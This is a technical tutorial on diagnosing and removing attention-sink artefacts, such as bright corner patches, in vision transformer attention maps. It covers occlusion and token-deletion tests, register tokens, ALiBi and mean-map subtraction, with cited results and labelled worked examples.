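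Padding moves the content inwards. For example, we can shrink an image to 192 by 192 pixels and add a 16-pixel border, which puts the old corner one patch in from the edge. A positional sink should stay on the outermost patch, which now contains only padding. However, a network can also use the padding as evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a network that recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding at the image borders, which in those pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, so it is safer to try at least two types.

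### Covering the pixels and deleting the token

The checks so far concern the map. To test whether the model's answer depends on the corner, we can cover the corner's pixels, run the model again, and record how much the score of the predicted class changes. The score before the softmax is better for this than the probability, which hardly changes when the model is very confident.

Covering any patch can change the score, so the change from covering the bright corner needs to be compared with the changes from covering other patches in the same way, including the other corners. The bright corner matters if its effect is consistently larger over many images.

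The choice of cover also matters. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet images. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and often changed even when the least relevant patches were covered first. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Covering a single corner is a much smaller change, but plain background from the same image is still a better cover than black.

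Jain and colleagues recommend leaving out the tokens of the unwanted patches instead. In their tests, a small vision transformer mostly kept its predictions or moved to related classes. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a method for finding misleading evidence. They removed each of the 196 patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 in turn and calculated

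Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_(−k)

where ŷ is the probability of the correct class for the full image and ŷ_(−k) is the probability without token k. They then divided the largest value outside the object's box by the largest value inside it. On images that all three of their models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for a model trained to reconstruct missing patches. Patches outside the object often have some influence, then, and a corner should be compared with other background patches and not with zero.

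Kang and colleagues argue that removing a token isolates the effect of losing its information. This is reasonable for an ordinary patch but not for a sink. When we cover the pixels, the token stays in the sequence with its positional embedding, and a positional sink can still absorb attention. Any change in the score then comes from the content of the patch. When we delete the token, the model loses both the content and the sink. Every other token's attention is then redistributed among the remaining tokens, which can change the score even if the corner was blank.

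Registers are a good example because they don't represent any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced the registers' vectors layer by layer while 1,000 images passed through the network. Replacing them with zeros made attention drift further from the intact model's at each successive layer, but replacing them with the average register vector over many images left the attention patterns largely the same. The attention patterns therefore depended on the registers holding something, but little on information specific to each image.

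We can also replace a corner token with its average vector in each layer, a test that falls between covering its pixels and deleting it. This keeps the sink but removes everything specific to the image, including any information the token has gathered from other patches. If this lowers the score but covering the pixels doesn't, the token may be storing information about the whole image. If only deletion lowers the score, the model probably needs the sink but not its contents.

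Deletion can also have too little effect. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that other suitable tokens can take over as sinks when the original ones are removed. An unchanged score after deletion may therefore only mean that another token replaced the sink, and the next map may have a bright spot somewhere else.

### Comparing with a class-specific map

A class-specific method such as GenAtt may treat a sink quite differently from rollout. If o_i is a head's output for token i and y is the class score, the gradient for the weight that i gives to j is

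∂y/∂H(i, j) = (∂y/∂o_i) · v_j

where v_j is the value vector of token j. A sink with a value near zero therefore has a gradient near zero and can disappear from the GenAtt map, however much attention it receives.

If the corner disappears from the class-specific maps for every class, it is more likely to be an artefact. If it is bright for one class and dark for another, the token probably affects the choice between them. The corner's pixels may still not matter, because the token may hold information from elsewhere in the image. Class-specific maps are only estimates, so a careful covering test should count for more where the two disagree.

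### When edges and corners hold real evidence

Medical images often have marks near the edge, and some of these marks correlate with the diagnosis. Bobowicz, Rygusik and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Deep Learning System for Classification of Breast Lesions*, trained a model to separate mammograms with cancer from those without. A convolutional network turned each patch into a vector, and a separate attention step averaged these vectors with learned weights before classification. The model was not a vision transformer, and its maps were not rollout maps.

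The first results were surprisingly good after very little training, which made the researchers suspicious. In the attention maps, the brightest patches were at the edge of the image near the chest wall. Some images had a bright line there because of a misaligned collimator, the part of the machine that limits the X-ray beam, and most of the images with the line were cancer cases. The researchers removed a strip 20 pixels wide from every image and trained the model again:

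| Edge lines in the images | accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 82.8% | 0.866 |
| Removed | 76.4% | 0.846 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The differences are not large compared with the variation between the five training runs, whose standard deviations in accuracy were 2.0 and 4.0 points. But the attention also moved to patches with diagnostic value. The line was an artefact of the imaging equipment, but the attention to it reflected something the model had learned, so dismissing the bright edge as an artefact of the map would have hidden the fault.

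Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. It was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from the two largest sources. Heat maps averaged over 100 images were especially strong at the corners, where technicians had placed metal tokens to mark the patient's left or right side.

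An image's source helps predict pneumonia because 34.2% of the images from one hospital system showed the disease, compared with 1.2% from the other. Ranking images by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't prove that the pneumonia model used the metal tokens.

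The hospital network also shows how a covering test can miss real evidence. On average, each of 35.7 of the 49 regions in its heat map was enough on its own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the metal token would probably have changed the answer very little, even though the network used it.

Pasting the contents of a bright corner into other images helps show whether the corner is an artefact. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag weakened the classifier's horse prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to a second model, a deep neural network. The first classifier was of a type that predates vision transformers, but the test works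 for any model.

Vision transformers can depend on similar evidence. Kang and colleagues found ImageNet pictures in which the most influential tokens lay on watermarks. They also fine-tuned three vision transformers on mammograms, and in some images the influential tokens were outside the breast, for example on chest fat. These selected examples don't show how often this happens. Kang and colleagues also measured influence by removing tokens, so only a covering test would confirm that the pixels were responsible.

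### Combining the results

Two results matter most, namely where the bright spot goes and what happens to the class score when we cover the pixels.

| Bright spot in unrelated images and after moving the content | effect of covering the corner's pixels | most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the corner | no larger than for other patches | artefact |
| Stays in the corner | clearly larger | sink on a patch that also holds evidence |
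| Depends on the content and moves with it | clearly larger | real evidence |
| Depends on the content and moves with it | no larger than for other patches | sink that varies with the image, or evidence that other patches also contain |

The following made-up example uses all the checks. A ViT-Base classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. Its rollout map is dark except for the top-left patch, which has 45% of the map's total. That patch contains a metal marker with the letter L.

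The other tokens give this patch about 10% of their attention in every layer, and the patch attends almost only to itself. The formula predicts a share of 46% for a sink of this strength, which fully accounts for the brightness. The same patch averages 44% in 200 holiday photographs, so the marker is evidently not the cause.

We then swap the marker with a patch of plain background at the bottom right. The top-left patch still has 45%, while the patch that now contains the marker has 0.9%, about three times as much as an ordinary patch. The marker does attract some attention, but the sink hid this on the original map.

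Covering the marker with background lowers the score for pneumonia from 2.0 to 0.8, and the probability from 88% to 69%. Covering other patches one at a time changes the score by 0.1 on average and never by more than 0.4. Deleting the token lowers the score further, to 0.3, but the extra 0.5 could come from losing the sink, so it is not evidence about the marker. The corner is bright in the GenAtt map for pneumonia and dark in the map for the healthy class.

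The covering test gives similar results on 300 other X-rays with the marker, and pasting the marker into X-rays without one raises their pneumonia scores. The case belongs in the second row of the table. The brightness is an artefact, but the model does use the marker, and a method that removed only the sink would make the map cleaner without correcting that fault.

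## Removing the artefact and what the removal changes

There are two ways to remove a bright corner. One is to edit the map after the model has run, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The other is to change the model so that the sink no longer forms on a patch. This may alter what the model computes, so anyone who tested the old model for faithfulness needs to test the new one too. Changing the model also won't necessarily improve its answers. When Berger and colleagues steered attention towards the centre, their model's scores hardly changed.

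### Clipping the colours and masking the sink

The mildest repair changes only the colour scale. In the earlier example, where the sink held 46% of the map, even an object patch with five times the ordinary share, or 1.4%, looked almost black. If the scale stops at 1.4%, that patch gets the brightest colour and ordinary patches fall a fifth of the way up the scale. The corner gets the same colour as the object patch despite having about thirty times its share, so the caption should give the corner's true value.

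One simple rule is to cap the scale at the 99th percentile. On a 14 by 14 grid, about two patches then exceed the cap. This would not be enough for DINOv2's block of four sinks on a 16 by 16 grid, because at least one of them would still set the limit.

Masking goes further and removes the sink from the map. The simplest version sets the sink's share to zero in the finished map and rescales the rest, which leaves the ranking of the other patches unchanged. Another version sets the sink's column to zero in the attention matrices and rescales each row to sum to 1. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* does this to a language model's beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of the text that often receives a lot of attention.

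The two versions can give different rollout maps because deleting the column also deletes the attention that passed through the sink. Suppose that in layer 1 a sink gives 80% of its attention to patch b and 20% to patch d, while all other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the class token gives 80% to the sink and 10% each to b and d. With the usual equal split, the class token's rollout row is 0.50 for itself, 0.20 for the sink, 0.21 for b and 0.09 for d.

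| Treatment of the sink | b | d |
|---|---|---|
| Mask it in the finished map | 70% | 30% |
| Delete its column in every layer | 50% | 50% |

Masking the finished map is better if the sink may hold information from other patches. If the sink's value vectors are close to zero, it passes on almost nothing, and deleting its column is closer to what the model does.

Either version also hides any evidence in the sink's own patch, so the covering test should come first. Drawing masked patches in grey helps, because readers would take the darkest colour to mean a share of zero.

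Discarding weak weights usually keeps the sink and removes weights on other tokens, so it doesn't fix the problem. Discarding the strongest weights would remove the sink, but also the strongest links to real evidence.

### Subtracting the average map

Another option is to subtract whatever the model does in every image. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* studied a vision-language model whose images pass through a SigLIP vision transformer. The researchers noticed that it attended to the same set of tokens in many images, which fits the fixed sinks that others found in SigLIP. For each layer l and image t they computed

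D_l(t) = max(0, N_l(t) − M_l)

Here N_l(t) is the head-averaged attention matrix, whose rows sum to 1, and M_l is its average over the dataset. The maximum applies to each entry separately and sets negative differences to zero. The study applied this step before measuring attention to objects. It used single layers, not rollout, and did not examine corners specifically.

The same formula works on finished rollout maps. Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has a sink at the top left:

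| | top left | top right | bottom left | bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This image | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Dataset average | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Positive difference | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

The sink disappears and the bottom left patch stands out. But the top right patch also drops to zero, although it had 10% of the total attention. The resulting map shows where an image receives more attention than usual, so a dark patch may still have a large share of the attention.

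The positive differences add up to 1 minus the overlap between the two maps, which is 0.17 here. If an image's map has an overlap of 0.99 with the average, only 1% of the total remains, and rescaling it to the full colour range would mostly display noise. Using the same colour limits for all images avoids this.

For rollout, subtracting after multiplying the layers is also better. Subtracting in each layer, before adding the identity matrix and dividing by the row sum, gives the residual connection most of the weight. If the positive differences in a row sum to 0.17, the residual connection's share of that row rises from 50% to 1/1.17, or 85%.

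Subtracting the average map reduces the share of sinks, but also of evidence that is always in the same place. Suppose 80% of a hospital's X-rays have a marker at the top left, and the model relies on it. The marker's patch gets 30% of the map when the marker is there and 2% when it isn't, for an average of 24.4%. In one X-ray with the marker, a patch showing diseased tissue has 12%, against an average of 2%. Before the subtraction, the marker has two and a half times the share of the diseased patch. Afterwards, the marker has 5.6 points and the diseased patch has 10, so the model appears to rely mainly on the disease. If every X-ray had the marker and its share were always the same, subtraction would remove it completely.

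A safer choice is to subtract the average map over unrelated images, which can't contain the marker. This should still cancel a fixed sink while keeping attention to the marker. But an average over ordinary photographs also includes attention to subjects in the centre, so subtracting it may wrongly darken the middle of an X-ray's map. An average over noise images avoids this problem but may not reproduce the sink at its usual strength.

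### Training with register tokens

The best-known change to the model is to add tokens that can hold the information it would otherwise store in background patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* adds a few of these register tokens to the sequence just after the network turns the patches into tokens. They start as learned vectors, the same for every image, and go through all the layers with the other tokens. The network trains with them from the beginning and discards them after the last layer.

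The researchers trained DINOv2-Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from the attention maps. Tasks that need a prediction for every pixel seemed to have an optimal number of registers, whereas ImageNet accuracy kept improving as the number grew. They used four in their other experiments, which compared three training methods with and without registers:

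| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K, mean IoU (%) | NYU depth error | object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

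ADE20K tests whether simple classifiers can label every pixel from the model's patch tokens, and the NYU task tests whether they can predict every pixel's distance. Object discovery uses similarities between patches to find an object without labels, and the score is the percentage of images in which it finds one correctly.

Adding registers barely changed classification performance, and it greatly improved object discovery only for DeiT III and DINOv2. For OpenCLIP, the object discovery method compared value vectors, which hardly show the outliers even without registers, so the registers had little to remove. DINOv2 with registers still scored lower than the original DINO, which has no outliers and scores 61.9%.

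Probes give an idea of how much of the outliers' information the registers took over. In a model without registers, a probe identified the type of aircraft in a picture from an outlier patch with 73.3% accuracy. In a model with one register, which had no outlier patches, a probe on the register reached 71.1%. Ordinary patches kept almost the same information about their own position and pixels.

All of this concerns stray patches with large norms. The study did not test whether registers remove a fixed corner sink. They may not, because the network in which Nozawa and colleagues found a bright corner patch already had registers. Larchenko and colleagues removed fixed sinks, but they also replaced the unusual positional embeddings that probably caused them.

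Recent models such as DINOv3 and ViT-5 include registers by default, according to *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (Yang, Neskovic and colleagues, 2026). Many users will therefore use registers without having chosen them.

### Adding a register without retraining

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* adds a register to an already trained model. The method depends on a few feed-forward neurons that produce the large norms. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, the outliers appear after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer are consistently very active on them.

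To find such neurons, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over the outlier patches of many images and kept the most active ones, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-Large. They then added an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. On each run, the program finds the highest activity of each chosen neuron on any token, copies it to the extra token, and sets that neuron to zero on every other token. The large norm then forms on the extra token. The same procedure can move an outlier to any patch, but editing randomly chosen neurons has little effect.

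For DINOv2-Large, the researchers could compare the result with a model that had trained with four registers:

| DINOv2-Large | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K, mean IoU (%) | object discovery (%) | attention map, mean IoU (%) | attention map, pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 91.4 |
| Register added afterwards | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 38.9 | 87.6 |

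The last two columns compare the class token's last-layer attention with object outlines. Trained registers improved one of these measures but not the other, although the maps look much cleaner. In OpenCLIP, the added register raised the mean IoU from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered the pixel accuracy from 76.0% to 74.2%. On the other tasks, the added register did nearly as well as the trained ones. None of these figures measures faithfulness, which would require a deletion test.

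Setting the neurons that produce the large activations to zero without adding a register cut OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. An attention bias, which gives every head one additional key and value that belong to no token, restored all of the lost accuracy. The key and value came from the added register, averaged over 1,000 images. The sink is therefore necessary in this model, but it can be constant. A rollout program has to treat the bias as an extra token without image content, or the rows of the attention matrices will sum to less than 1.

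Another experiment showed that an outlier can hide its own patch from the model. Writing a misleading word on an object made CLIP give the wrong answer for 50.5% of about 1,000 photographs. That share fell to 7.5% when the researchers moved the outliers onto the word, about the same as when the word was painted over. If corner sinks do the same, removing one could allow the model to read a label in that corner that it had ignored.

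The study looked at stray outliers rather than corners, and it leaves out other possible causes, including positional embeddings. In DINOv2-Base, attention gathers at the corner before the norms jump, so editing neurons in a later layer would come too late to prevent it.

This matters more for rollout than for a map of the last layer. If the repair removes the sink in the 46% example from only the last six of the twelve layers, the last layer's map is clean, but the corner still has 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of the class token's rollout row.

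### Separating the class token from the patches

In *EDIT*, Sun, Feng and Wang (2025) address a different attention sink, the class token. They found that it received more than ten times as much attention as the average patch in two DeiT III models. They argue that mixing it with the patches makes attention serve two conflicting purposes, describing the image and summarising it for the classifier.

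The design has two parallel parts, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, the patches attend only to one another and no longer to the class token. In the decoder, the class token gathers information from the patches through a separate attention step after every encoder layer, and all these steps share weights.

| Size | ImageNet accuracy, DeiT III | ImageNet accuracy, EDIT | ADE20K, DeiT III | ADE20K, EDIT |
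|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 73.6% | 75.5% | – | – |
| Small | 81.3% | 81.8% | 45.2% | 47.2% |
| Base | 83.6% | 83.7% | 49.0% | 49.9% |

When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, EDIT has almost no gain in classification at base size. With more training data, it gained 0.4 points for the small model and 0.3 for the base model. EDIT also uses more computation, which may account for part of these gains.

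The evidence about maps is two pictures, of a dessert and a kitten, in which the class token's attention narrows from outlines to the main object over the layers. Sun and colleagues did not test for corner sinks or stray patches, and their design may not prevent either. The patches can no longer put surplus attention on the class token, so they must put it on other patches, as they seem to do in SigLIP.

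### Removing the special position

If the positional embeddings cause a corner sink, replacing them should remove it. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, replaced the positional coding of a small DINOv2 and a small DINOv3 with ALiBi (attention with linear biases). ALiBi adds nothing to the tokens. Instead it lowers the attention score between two patches according to their distance:

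score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d − distance(i, j)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key, d is their dimension, and distances are scaled so that the largest in the image is 1. If two patches match a query equally well, one at the largest distance gets 37% (e⁻¹) of the weight of one at distance zero. Distances also wrap around the edges of the image, so a patch at the left edge is close to one at the right. If they wrap in both directions, every patch has the same set of distances to the others, so on a blank image every patch receives the same total attention from the other patches.

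The new coding required only fine-tuning. The researchers trained each changed model to reproduce the original model's output tokens, except for the four entries that depended most on position. They then tested how well a linear probe could predict a patch's coordinates from its token, mainly on microscope images with no preferred direction. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 or less for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

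| Model | original coding | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.97 | −0.31 |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 in the same way with a fixed wave-like position code brought the bias back, so the improvement depended on ALiBi, not just on retraining. The ALiBi version of DINOv2 labelled pixels in standard photographs about as well as the original, and both ALiBi models gave much more even results on microscope images. In large versions of an image, however, the tokens of the ALiBi DINOv2 followed local colour and texture instead of large objects.

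The main experiments measured position in the output tokens, not in attention maps, and did not test for corner sinks. The DINOv2 model also already had registers. Ordinary classifiers may gain less, since the probe scored only 0.07 on a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels and 0.12 on CLIP.

### Letting a head do nothing

Gating works around the requirement that every row of attention sum to 1. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor g before the layer adds it to the token. If g can fall close to zero when a head has nothing useful to add, the head doesn't need a sink. Similar factors may explain why the diffusion transformer DiT has weak sinks, but this is not evidence that gates would remove a corner sink from a classifier.

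Gating would also change how to compute rollout. If all heads have a gate of 0.1, the layer adds only a tenth of its usual attention output, and the adjusted matrix should be (0.1W + I)/1.1, which gives a residual share of 91%. Standard rollout would still use 50% and overstate how much the tokens mix.

### Clean maps in large models

Registers may remove the artefact from an attention map without making the map a better guide to the model's output. Most last-layer maps rely on the assumption that the class token's final vector is a weighted average of what the patches contain, with the attention map giving the weights. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this assumption. If the class token takes most of its information from registers, a map of the patches covers only a small part of what the token receives.

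They studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. First they measured how the class token's last-layer attention divides between patches and registers on photographs from the COCO dataset. The class token attended mainly to patches in the small and base models, and more to registers in the large and giant models. The split varied widely between images in the giant model, and for some images the class token gave the patches almost no attention.

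Registers can receive high attention yet add little to the output, since their value vectors might be small or might repeat what the patches contain. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the last attention step using only the patches, then using only the registers. They compared each result with the full output using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same images close together and the same images far apart. For the small and base models, the patch-only output agreed almost perfectly with the full output. This agreement was lower in larger models, and in the giant model the register-only output matched the full output more closely.

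In another test, they trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and applied it to the patch-only and register-only outputs. It did poorly on the patch-only outputs of the two larger models. They conclude that information about the class doesn't come from the patches in the last layer. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the patch-only output might hold the same information in a form this classifier hadn't learned to use. Training a second classifier on the patch-only output would show whether it does.

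A clean map can still be misleading. In one example, the giant model with registers produced a map without the bright spots that appeared in the version without them. But the vector that the class token gathered from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the layer's full output, so the two were practically unrelated. Lappe and Giese say that not all images show such a large gap.

### The same separation without registers

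The class token can also bypass the patches through its own residual connection. In DINOv2 models without registers, Lappe and Giese measured how much the class token keeps in the last layer and how much it takes from the patches, comparing the two parts by vector length. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the kept part dominated in the giant model. The giant model's class token was already very similar to its final state in the second-to-last layer, whereas in the smaller models it changed sharply in the last layer. Kernel alignment again showed that the patch contribution alone represented the full output poorly in the larger models.

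Their explanation is that very large models have more capacity than the task requires and finish summarising the image before the last layer. The models can then store the summary in background patches, registers or the class token. They recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the intermediate layers, and using training to stop patches from storing global information. They did not build such a model, and leave open whether it would classify images less well.

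Other findings limit how far the argument extends. OpenCLIP-Base recovered accuracy with a constant attention bias, which suggests that it did not need image-specific information in its sink. This is consistent with Lappe and Giese, who found no separation in the base-sized DINOv2. Average vectors can also replace the registers of DINO models with little change to the attention patterns. This earlier finding doesn't contradict the result for the giant model, because the content that passes along those patterns may still change.

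Researchers also disagree about what registers hold. In the giant model, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, which makes it look like a constant. Lappe and Giese found that this high similarity comes from a few very large entries. The normalisation step before attention shrinks those entries, so smaller differences between images can still affect the output.

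All these experiments concern the last layer. Rollout also follows information from the patches into the registers and keeps what the class token gathered earlier, both of which a last-layer map leaves out. Suppose the class token gives 80% of its last-layer attention to a register, 15% to patch a and 5% to patch b. One layer earlier, the register gives 10% to a and 90% to b, while the other tokens attend only to themselves.

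| Map, after dropping the register | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 75% | 25% |
| Attention rollout | 32% | 68% |

The last-layer map points to the wrong patch, and rollout corrects it. But rollout doesn't use the register's values, and it gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, which poorly describes the giant model's last layer. Lappe and Giese did not test rollout, so whether it gives faithful maps for such models is an open question.

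### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in the access they require and in what they cost:

| Remedy | what it requires | extra cost each time the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping or masking | the finished map | none |
| Mean subtraction | maps of a reference set of images | none |
| Register without retraining | the ability to edit activations | one more token |
| ALiBi | fine-tuning | more memory, 765 instead of 240 MB for a 1,500 by 1,500 pixel image |
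| Trained registers | training from scratch | under 2% more computation for 4 registers, up to 6% for 16 |
| EDIT | training from scratch | 12% to 15% more computation |

Clipping the colours is usually the first thing to try if the model can't be retrained, since it removes nothing from the map. If the tests indicate that the corner is an artefact, masking it in the finished map is also reasonable. Adding a register is worth trying when the patch tokens are needed, for example to outline objects, and the sinks have large norms. These norms are best checked in the second-to-last layer, because in DINOv2-Large they drop again in the last one. If the sinks have ordinary norms, there is little excess activation to move into the register.

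Someone training a new model can include four registers with little extra computation, then average its maps over unrelated images to see whether a corner sink has formed anyway. If it has, the positional embedding at that corner is the first thing to inspect. ALiBi suits those who can fine-tune a model and work with images that have no natural top or centre, such as microscope images. For a large or giant model, registers may still improve predictions for each pixel, but a clean last-layer map needs a deletion test before anyone relies on it.

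None of these remedies helps when the model depends on a marker in the corner. Someone who can retrain the model should remove the marker from the training images, as Bobowicz and colleagues did with the bright lines in their mammograms. Someone who can't should cover the marker in every image before running the model, and check how much accuracy falls.
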